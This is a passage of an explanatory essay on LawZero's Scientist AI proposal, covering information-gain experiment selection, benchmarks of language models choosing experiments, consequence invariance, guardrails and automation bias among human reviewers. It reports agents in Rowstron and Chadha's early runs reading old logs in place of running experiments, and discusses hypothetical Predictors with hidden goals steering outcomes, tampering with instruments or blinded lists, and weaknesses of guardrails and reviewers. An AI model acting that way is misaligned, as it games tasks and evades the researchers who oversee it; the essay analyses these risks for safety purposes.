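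That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. They are consistent with 57 problems for LLM-AutoSciLab but only 38 for the Bayesian method, of which just three would have been hard. The simulated physics problems also had no measurement noise, which makes disagreement between theories a better guide than it would be in a laboratory, where two theories may make very different predictions about something the instruments can barely measure. Expected information gain allows for this because it is lower when noise makes the possible results overlap.

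Errors in the posterior can also make the system undervalue the experiments that would correct them. If the system wrongly gave the disposal theory a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, it would estimate the gain from experiment 1 at 0.025 bits instead of 0.53, and rank it below many less useful tests. Such errors are a practical concern because a neural network would approximate the Scientist AI's posterior. Sampling reduces the danger a little, since the generator would still suggest experiment 1 occasionally.

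Even a correct estimate of information gain may not match what people want to learn. Lindley intended his measure for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than a decision. If the disposal and production theories both implied the same treatment, an experiment that decided between them would provide information but wouldn't change how patients are treated.

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, found such a conflict in data on 36 proteins. In each round, their software chose 96 variants of a protein and looked up their measurements in existing records. They scored it on how well it could then rank all the variants and how well it could identify the best ones. When they replaced random choices with a rule that favoured variants with high or uncertain predictions, the score for identifying the best variants rose from 0.36 to 0.41, but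 the ranking score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The better rule therefore depended on what the laboratory wanted to use the results for.

### How well do current systems choose experiments?

The 2025 paper describes the experiment generator as part of a research plan. Most of the evidence about how well software can choose experiments comes from language models that act as agents, an approach LawZero wants to avoid. Studies of these agents can show whether software chooses well, but not whether a system without goals would do equally well.

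In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who used the same second AI to write and run their code. *TasteVal* compared each model with the best expert attempt on the task.

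Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

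The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

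TasteVal's tasks also suit software unusually well, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the scores. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is a reason not to assume the main result would carry over to a biology laboratory.

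The 2025 proposal relies on the system to predict how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asking them to predict the scores. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. An estimator of information gain built on predictions this accurate would be useful but would make many mistakes.

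In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, tested whether models can discover rules they could not have read about. They invented five virtual worlds with unfamiliar laws, and each world had about five hidden rules. In their system, Albert, one language-model role proposes theories and experiments, another chooses among them and a third carries out the experiments. The researchers counted the best of three attempts.

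The results varied greatly between worlds. In the cause-and-effect world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring did not penalise false rules, so a model that guessed freely could score as well as a more careful one.

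In a separate test, Rowstron and Chadha asked Albert to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, and each one after that deducted points. When the models could write their own analysis code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Giving the models code or a memory of useful strategies did surprisingly little by itself to improve the overall score. Some models wrote optimisation programs too large to finish in the time allowed.

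In early runs, some of Albert's agents also tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Old logs are an easy source of information, and the original set-up did not rule them out. Rowstron and Chadha then restricted what the agents could see.

### Do the models learn from the results?

A language model might suggest good experiments only because it has read a lot of biology. In that case, seeing the results of earlier experiments would not improve its later suggestions. Gupta and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion in 2025, after finding that a language-model agent did about as well when they shuffled the results it received.

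*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It used existing images of cells in which researchers had switched off one gene at a time. In each of ten rounds, the model chose 100 genes from about 8,000, looking for those that affected a particular feature of the cells' appearance. Across ten features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 such genes when it saw the results of earlier rounds, 20.4 when it did not, and 18.4 when the results were shuffled. Random selection yielded 11.0. The prompt was just as long with shuffled results, so the improvement must have come from the information in the real ones.

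The older Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 genes with feedback and 20.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were not on the list, compared with 9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed the benefit of feedback because their models were too weak to use it.

Some of the improvement came from a fairly simple strategy in which the model tried the relatives of any gene that had an effect. The prompt helped by listing the most common first letters of successful gene names. Feedback helped most when related genes tended to have the same effect. This is a sensible way to find more genes, but it differs from choosing the experiment that best separates two theories.

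Zeng and Luo found no such benefit in their protein data. Claude Opus 5 chose measurements no better than a fixed rule did, scoring 0.377 for finding the best variants compared with the rule's 0.383. Repeated feedback did not detectably improve on a single recommendation made at the start. But the results were too uncertain to show that the methods were equally good. Opus 5 also chose among selection rules and settings rather than individual variants, which may have limited its use of biological knowledge.

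Training software specifically to learn from results may work better. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,349 past gene-editing screens, which switch genes on or off to see which ones matter. As in Lampinen and colleagues' work, the network learned from old experiments how to choose new ones, using the results so far to decide which genes to test next. On 20 newer screens, a language model chose the first three batches of genes and the network chose the other seven. Together they found 27.7 per cent of the relevant genes after testing about 5 per cent of the candidates, nearly six times as many as random choice would find. The combination did better than either the network or language models alone.

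All these studies gave the software a question and tested how well it pursued the answer. Choosing the question seems to be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored each model by how often it agreed with experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The score doesn't measure whether the research succeeded, so a model could lose points for being right when the experts were wrong.

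In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In a human-run loop, the lead researcher would still decide which question to pursue, and the software would work on how to answer it.

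## Can a system that suggests experiments remain free of goals?

LawZero's publications give different impressions of whether a Scientist AI would look for new evidence. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training an experiment generator to favour tests with a high expected information gain. They presented this as a way to design experiments without reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. But in March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the system "neither performs experiments itself" nor desires any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. It would average across two equally supported theories instead of seeking a test, and users would have "no channel" for giving it a drive to seek one.

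An experiment generator looks very much like such a channel. When a researcher asks for a test to settle a question, it returns one that its training favoured for that purpose.

One explanation is that the two texts describe different stages of the project. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the system to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand data and plans no experiments. He added that people could later use it to plan experiments. On this reading, the March 2026 statement is about the Predictor, and the generator would be added to the Predictor later. The statement would then be too broad as a description of the complete system.

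### Separating the score from the search

A Predictor can supply everything needed to rank experiments without favouring any of them. For the test that blocks the nerve cells' disposal of the protein, ordinary Scaffold code could get three probabilities from the Predictor: that the disposal theory is true (0.5), that the result will be positive if it is true (0.9), and that the result will be positive if the production theory is true instead (0.1). From these, the code would calculate a gain of 0.53 bits. It would do the same for every test on a list written by the researchers, then sort the list by gain.

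The Predictor would give the same three answers to someone who had no interest in running the test. The preference for informative experiments is in the line of code that sorts the list, and anyone can read and change that line.

A learned generator of experiments is harder to describe as free of goals. Its training rewards it for proposing tests with a high estimated information gain, which is a predicted effect of someone carrying out the test. The generator favours outcomes in which uncertainty falls, although it does not favour any particular theory, since a positive and a negative result would be equally informative. On LawZero's own account, this narrow preference about the world counts as goal-directedness.

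Fornasiere and colleagues already allow the generator, the component that proposes hypotheses and arguments, to sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving ones, provided that a neutral estimator of probabilities checks them. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The same arrangement could cover experiments, with the generator searching for informative ones and the Predictor only scoring what it finds.

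This is probably the best way to reconcile the two texts, but experiments differ from arguments in an important way. A bad argument does little damage once the Predictor has given its steps a low probability. With experiments, though, if a thousand are equally informative and the researchers see only ten, the scores of those ten may all be accurate, but checking them would not reveal whether the generator had left out certain kinds of experiment.

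### What training may not reward

The claim that the Predictor has no goals rests mainly on consequence invariance, the requirement that nothing in training reward or select it for what its outputs cause. Bengio and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to the quantity that training minimises, to each update of the network and to the choice among saved versions. An engineer may choose the version that best fits the fixed dataset, but may not choose one because its answers led to better laboratory results or because a simulation predicts that they would.

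The 2025 generator would learn by being rewarded for the predicted effects of its suggestions. The 2026 rule forbids training the Predictor this way, so the two have to be separate, with no training signal passing from the generator to the Predictor. If engineers saved money by training one network for both jobs, they would lose the property that the safety argument depends on.

The Predictor may still learn about consequences. If a protocol would fill the room with toxic vapour, the Predictor should give that outcome a high probability when someone asks. Training can penalise it for getting the probability wrong, but not for the release of the vapour itself.

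A system could make accurate forecasts and still pursue a goal, as an example in the 2026 paper shows. A marker moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast the system publishes, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system with a hidden preference for position 10 could steer the marker there by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the marker was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

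Formally, consequence invariance requires that swapping futures which the prior treats as equivalent make no difference. In the example, left and right are mirror images. A consequence-invariant system that pulled the marker towards 10 on one side would have to pull it equally hard towards −10 on the other, and at zero it would have to forecast 50 per cent. This rules out steering to 10 from every position but not steering to zero, because a pull towards zero from both sides is unchanged when left and right are swapped. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit. They also call the formal requirement strong and difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and they have not fully worked out how it relates to the informal rule.

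In practice, training on a fixed dataset does much to keep the system free of goals. Suppose a training run begins in March with 10,000 records. In April the laboratory runs an experiment the system suggested and gets a surprising result. The existing Predictor does not change. In June the engineers add that result and 199 others, each labelled as a measurement or as something a person reported, and train a new Predictor on all 10,200. Manipulating the April experiment could not have improved the first Predictor's score, which depended only on the records from March.

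Bengio and colleagues also suggest splitting the training objective into two parts. One learns explanations from the dataset, and the other learns what those explanations imply about the future. Corrections to the forecasts do not change the explanations, so a theory cannot gain weight because its forecasts would have convenient effects.

### What does the safety theorem prove?

Even if nothing rewards a Predictor for pursuing a goal, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts a limit on the chance of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. The theorem states:

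P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by roughly how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

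Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of comparable Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. This is only an illustration, as the theorem does not assume independence, and nobody has measured R.

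They expect C to be small because training gives no signal that points towards harm. Others dispute this. One reader of the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that engineers fit predictors to past observations and do not ask a confined, scheming agent for forecasts. Another replied that the model that fits the data best may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are unusually general. If so, training for accuracy would favour dangerous Predictors and C could be large.

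Bengio and colleagues accept that training could favour dangerous Predictors indirectly, through features such as capability or fit to the data. They reply that a hidden goal-seeker would have to reveal itself in the system's written explanations or make coordinated errors, which training penalises. This argument is reasonable but informal. The proof takes only a few lines if we assume a limit on C, so its conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. A search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but finding none would not prove it.

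The wider safety case needs two more assumptions. The first is that a perfectly honest Predictor, used with the guardrail, is safe over a whole series of answers. The second is that the prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has built them to push the system towards a harmful result.

The case leaves out several kinds of danger:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
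- deliberate misuse
- several Predictors interacting
- agentic Scaffolds built around the Predictor
- a prior or data-collection process that someone has engineered to cause harm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The last two exclusions matter most for a human-run loop. A Scaffold that searches for informative experiments is at least slightly agentic. The system's suggestions would also influence the data collection, even if nobody engineered it.

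### What happens over many rounds?

In the mathematical model of a single run, the Predictor's answers cannot affect the data it learns from. Over several runs, its answers can affect the data that later Predictors learn from, because each Predictor helps choose the experiments whose results train the next.

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter defending the proposal wrote that the proposal does not involve training the model on the outcomes of experiments it suggests. That is true if "training on outcomes" means rewarding the model for them. But the research cycle described in the paper adds the results to the dataset, so later versions of the model would learn from them.

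Learning from a result is different from being rewarded for it. If the disposal test comes out positive, training on that record pushes the next Predictor to give such results a higher probability. It does not push the Predictor to recommend the test again, whereas reinforcement learning might if the laboratory had liked the result.

Retraining does not by itself select for influence, then. Selection would require some systems to survive or be copied because of the effects they had. A new Predictor starts with random weights, so it could pick up its predecessor's habits only through the data. Certain ordinary engineering decisions would change this:

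- *Choosing Predictors by their results.* A laboratory might train several Predictors and keep the one whose suggestions led to the most discoveries. The rule against selecting for consequences forbids this within a run, but the same choice between runs would create the same pressure.
- *Reusing old weights.* Starting each run from the previous Predictor would save computing time, but would also let a hidden tendency persist. Something else would still have to favour that tendency for it to grow.
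- *Rewarding the generator for real results.* The 2025 generator learns from simulated outcomes. If engineers instead rewarded it for how much uncertainty its suggestions removed in the laboratory, they would be using reinforcement learning on the real world.

Selection could also be unintentional. For example, one design might tend to suggest experiments on yeast and another experiments on nerve cells. Yeast is easier to predict, so successors of the first design would look more accurate. If managers keep funding that design because of its accuracy, they select for systems that steer research towards predictable subjects, even if every training run follows the rules.

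The loop can also go wrong without any selection. A Predictor that is wrongly confident in one theory undervalues the tests that would expose the mistake. The laboratory therefore runs other tests, the next dataset contains nothing new on the question, and the next Predictor may repeat the error. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the related point that when confidence builds up among theories that are all wrong, researchers need something outside that set of theories to check it against.

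As an outside check, a laboratory could reserve one experiment in ten for tests that people choose without seeing the ranking. If the Predictor did much worse on those than on the tests it had helped select, the researchers would know that the loop had drifted towards easy or familiar questions. They would also need to record every result, including failures, and how each test was chosen. Bayesian updating can allow for a biased choice of experiments if the records show how people chose them, but not if the records include only successes.

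### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can alter the event it describes. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and it can happen even with an estimate of information gain. Suppose the software rates the disposal test at 0.53 bits, so the lead researcher gives the test to her best technician, who gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The test then yields 0.53 bits on average, as predicted. If the software had rated it at 0.12 bits, she would have given it to a trainee who gets the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and that rating would also have been correct.

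When more than one answer would come true if given, the system cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice influences the laboratory. A hidden preference could affect that choice without causing any errors.

LawZero's main remedy is to ask counterfactual questions, about what would happen under conditions that may not hold. In the 2025 version, the system would make its forecast for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. If the test would normally go to an average technician with 80 per cent reliability, the only answer would be 0.28 bits. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a similar "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it.

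Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world in which nobody has read the rating, which is no longer the actual world once the researcher reads it. In the example, the answer of 0.28 would be wrong if reading it led her to choose the trainee or her best technician instead of the average one.

How much this matters depends on the question. The chance that a drug stops working when disposal is blocked barely depends on what the software predicts, because the prediction does not affect how nerve cells behave. For questions like that, the counterfactual answer is also the useful one. But a forecast of whether a research programme will produce a treatment by 2035 could affect the outcome, because funders and scientists may join or leave after seeing it.

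Fornasiere and colleagues propose a different counterfactual question, namely how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. They would repeat the question for many possible answers. In the example, the researcher would learn that a rating of 0.53 leads to a gain of 0.53 and a rating of 0.12 to a gain of 0.12. The Predictor would not have to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the Predictor evaluates such questions accurately.

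Someone or something still has to decide which rating to publish. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give this job to the Scaffold, code that people can inspect. It looks for answers that would remain correct after people read them and chooses among them by published, audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no answer would remain correct, it can choose one that comes close.

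Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range for a simple question runs from the value expected with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would reach. If an initial rating of 0.28 would send the test to the trainee, the system would report 0.12 to 0.28 bits. A fixed mathematical rule determines the range, so the system has nothing to select. However, a wide range is less helpful to a researcher who has to decide what to do next.

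### Experiments that tamper with the evidence

A system that scores experiments by what they reveal might give a high score to one that tampers with the source of the information. The 2025 paper discusses this danger only briefly. Whether tampering would score well depends on how the laboratory calculates the score.

Suppose someone adjusts the instrument that measures the protein so that it always reports a positive result. If the Predictor accurately models the adjustment, it will predict the same reading under either theory. The expected information gain is then zero, so a correctly calculated score does not reward faking a result.

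If the laboratory measures success by how confident the system becomes, it can reward misleading experiments. A Predictor that treated the faulty instrument as reliable would raise the probability of the disposal theory from 0.5 to 0.9 after one reading. After ten such readings, the odds in its favour would be about 3.5 billion to one, and the experiment would appear to be a great success. Rewarding predictability would have a similar flaw, because killing every cell makes the next measurement very easy to predict.

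Other kinds of tampering provide real information by forbidden means. In a blinded experiment, the people who assess the dishes do not know which ones received the drug. Opening the sealed list of treated dishes would reveal this at once, and an accurate estimate of information gain would give that action a high score. The agents in Rowstron and Chadha's early runs similarly tried to read the logs of previous attempts.

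The 2025 paper proposes excluding such behaviour from the definition of an experiment, and having the AI plan in an imagined world that does not contain its own computations. The AI would then gain nothing by planning to alter its code, because the code does not exist in that world. This should work for the kinds of tampering that designers think of. They would also have to protect the instruments, the sealed lists, the database and the software that labels the records.

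Instruments need particular care because the 2026 design treats their readings as facts, whereas it can give little weight to reports from a technician who often makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking for suspicious observations, but acknowledge that their design does not rule out attacks on the labelling process.

### When does a ranking become a policy?

Critics argue that the system could still act as an agent because of how people use it, even if the Predictor is neutral, the scores are accurate and nobody has tampered with the instruments.

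In the discussion of the 2025 paper, the commenter raymond d questioned its contrast between a chess engine, which has a goal, and a classifier, which does not. The commenter argued that it would be easy to train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that this classifier would differ from a chess-playing agent only in whether its output was labelled a "classification" or a "move".

The same applies to a ranked list of experiments. In computer science, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. If the lead researcher always runs the test at the top of the list, the ranking has become a policy for the laboratory, even though the software has not changed. Another commenter went further and claimed that acting on the system's advice in any way makes the system an agent.

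The reply defending the proposal was that agency depends more on how engineers create a system and what it tries to do than on what people do with its answers. In this account, agency is a spectrum. At the most agentic end is a system trained over several years to raise a company's share price, with many actions and observations every second. Today's language models, which companies train partly on the results of shorter tasks, are much less agentic. At the other end are systems whose training depends only on their outputs and not on what those outputs cause.

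The reply also suggests a way to tell a neutral ranking from a scheming one. An agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it has to change them when people change how they respond. Suppose the laboratory announces that it will now run the second test on the list instead of the first. A system trying to get the disposal test done would move it from first place to second, while one that only reported information gain would keep the same order.

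This is a good answer to the claim that any use of advice creates an agent, but it answers only part of the objection. It excludes self-fulfilling predictions, where several outputs are equally true. And according to the same reply, software that connects an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could, in principle, easily produce dangerous agency. A human-run feedback loop is slower, but if the people in it follow every suggestion, they do the same job as that software.

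By the end of the exchange, raymond d agreed that agency is a spectrum and that LawZero's proposals probably push a system away from the dangerous end. The remaining objections were that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, and that its protections seem likely to fail against superhuman systems.

Bengio also treats agency as a matter of degree and has suggested a way to measure it. He supposes that in the board game Go, about one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves. A player who moved at random would then have a 1 in 10^200 chance of winning, which gives a score of about 664 bits. The laws of physics have no goals and would score zero.

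Similar arithmetic shows how software and people can share the choice of an experiment. Picking one test out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of selection. If the software cuts the list to 32 and the lead researcher chooses from those on her own judgement, each contributes 5 bits. If she always takes the first of the 32, the software contributes all 10.

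## What can the people who approve the experiments catch?

A safety officer who receives the protocol for the disposal test can refuse it, but she may not know when she should. The protocol gives her a good deal of evidence about whether the test is dangerous, unethical or a waste of money, but almost none about whether it serves a purpose that nobody has stated.

### Four questions about one protocol

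An experienced reviewer can judge a known hazard fairly easily by comparing the materials, quantities and equipment listed in the protocol with past accidents. But she cannot recognise a hazard that nobody has documented. Suppose the Predictor could infer from scattered chemistry records that the compound and the blocking drug, each harmless alone, react to form a toxic gas. The reviewer would learn this only by asking the Predictor the right question, and a small trial in a fume hood might be the only way to check the answer.

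Whether an experiment is ethical depends on values, which people have to supply. As LawZero points out, the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. An ethics committee may still need the AI's help with facts, such as how likely a procedure is to cause pain to an animal.

The officer deciding whether a test is worth its cost can find the technician's hours and the price of the drugs in the protocol. The benefit is harder to check. If it is estimated at 0.53 bits, she can redo the arithmetic, but the probabilities come from the Predictor. She can partly judge those by how accurate its past forecasts were. If results it rated 90 per cent likely have occurred only 60 per cent of the time, she should distrust the estimate.

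A reviewer can rarely detect a hidden purpose from a single protocol, because an experiment that serves one can also be safe, ethical and informative. She would have to compare the software's suggestions with the alternatives it left out. Suppose 30 per cent of the equally informative candidates use an internet-connected robot, but eight of the ten she receives do. Random selection would produce at least eight only about once in 630 tries. But someone would have to think of counting the experiments that use such robots, and a person who checked hundreds of features would find some odd patterns by chance.

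### The automated guardrail

LawZero's guardrail would work alongside the human reviewers. Designers first specify a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the Scaffold releases an answer, and the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts both to odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and compares their logarithms:

Added risk = log(odds of H if released) − log(odds of H if withheld)

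A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, α, the Scaffold returns "no prediction" instead of the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the first figure.

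For suggested experiments, suppose a laboratory sets α at 0.69, which means withholding any suggestion that at least doubles the odds of harm.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Odds multiply by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 | Withhold |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 10 | Withhold |
| 20% | 30% | 1.7 | Release |

The last two rows show a weakness of comparing odds. The rule blocks a suggestion that adds about one chance in 100,000 of harm, but releases one that adds one chance in ten, because harm was already likely. A laboratory could cover the second case by adding an absolute limit, such as the 1 per cent limit on toxic exposure in the earlier example.

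The rule also measures the effect of showing people a suggestion, which depends on what they do next. Suppose running a test would add one percentage point to a background risk of 0.1 per cent. If the Predictor estimates that the safety officer will refuse such tests 95 per cent of the time, it will put the risk after release at only 0.15 per cent, and the suggestion will pass. The officer may then approve it because it passed. To avoid this circularity, designers could have the guardrail estimate how likely harm would be if someone ran the test.

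Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People have to specify the right harmful event, which they call a very difficult normative question in the 2026 paper and do not try to resolve. The rule also rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is reasonable for most laboratory tests but less so during an epidemic, when delaying a vaccine experiment could lead to deaths. And because the guardrail relies on the same Predictor as the rest of the system, both the ranking and the check could miss a hazard that is absent from the Predictor's data. A human reviewer is most useful here if she has relevant knowledge that the Predictor lacks.

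### Harmless experiments that add up

Bengio and colleagues also warn that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could together cause a larger harm. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 experiments, each of which multiplies the odds of a serious accident or misuse by 1.5. A guardrail that blocks only experiments that at least double the odds would allow all 20, because it compares each one with the risk left by the earlier experiments. If the odds began at one in a million, they would end at about one in 300.

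One remedy is to set a budget for the whole series. If the laboratory will let the odds no more than double over 20 experiments, and divides that allowance equally, each experiment may raise them by only about 3.5 per cent. All 20 would then fail the test. The 2026 paper suggests fixed shares or a running budget, but leaves the details to future work. With either approach, the designers must show how the individual risks combine.

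Experiments that each carry little risk may be dangerous in combination. One experiment might show how to grow a bacterium in bulk, another how to keep it alive in storage, and a third how it spreads through the air. Each has ordinary medical uses, but together they could help someone build a weapon. The guardrail might detect the danger at the third request if it had a record of the first two, but the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the Scaffold would have to supply that record. If three laboratories each made one of these requests, no single record would contain all three. A committee that reviews protocols one at a time could miss the combined danger for the same reason.

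### How often do experts accept bad advice?

Reviewers will sometimes accept a suggestion even though they know enough to reject it. Psychologists call this tendency to over-rely on automated advice *automation bias*. Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where experts decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer.

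The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the questions with persuasive citations may also have been harder. Still, a scientist AI would normally explain its suggestions, and reviewers most need to catch the mistaken ones that come with good explanations.

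Training does not eliminate the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The loss was probably larger on the three flawed cases, since the group's other recommendations were sound.

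Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

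Other trials are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted only 12 cases of harm from adopting its error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a mistake.

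None of these studies tested people who approve experiments, so the percentages can't be applied directly to them. Reviewers of AI-suggested experiments might do worse, because they often couldn't check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, and that adding explanations does not reliably help.

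The number of requests also affects what approvers catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes what AI companies call approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts start to accept them without looking. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. A laboratory that did the same would give its safety officer more time for each protocol, but would depend on software to decide which ones she sees.

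Over-reliance also makes the second check less useful. Suppose the guardrail misses 10 of every 100 dangerous suggestions. A reviewer who independently caught 65 per cent of those 10 would let through 3.5 on average. If the AI's explanations persuaded her so often that she caught only 35 per cent, she would let through 6.5. A reviewer who approved everything the guardrail passed would let through all 10.

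Requiring people to give reasons for their decisions can help them catch flaws. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with university students who had written short proposals for analysing data. An AI gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed, such as an irrelevant data source or an invalid inference. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason still accepted 41 per cent, and many of their reasons were superficial, but they did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions.

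A second opinion from different software may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). LawZero's guardrail uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers, so it would not be an independent second opinion.

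The order in which reviewers see information could also matter. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who saw an AI's recommendations needed less evidence before agreeing than people who did not, even though both groups performed equally well. A safety officer could therefore write down her own view of a protocol before seeing its ranking or estimated risk.

### How institutions review experiments now

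Laboratories already have formal reviews for some kinds of research. In the United States, a policy that the White House approved on 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies this term to work with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain listed outcomes, and could seriously harm society. A project that might meet the definition can receive federal funding only if an independent review body decides that it does not meet it.

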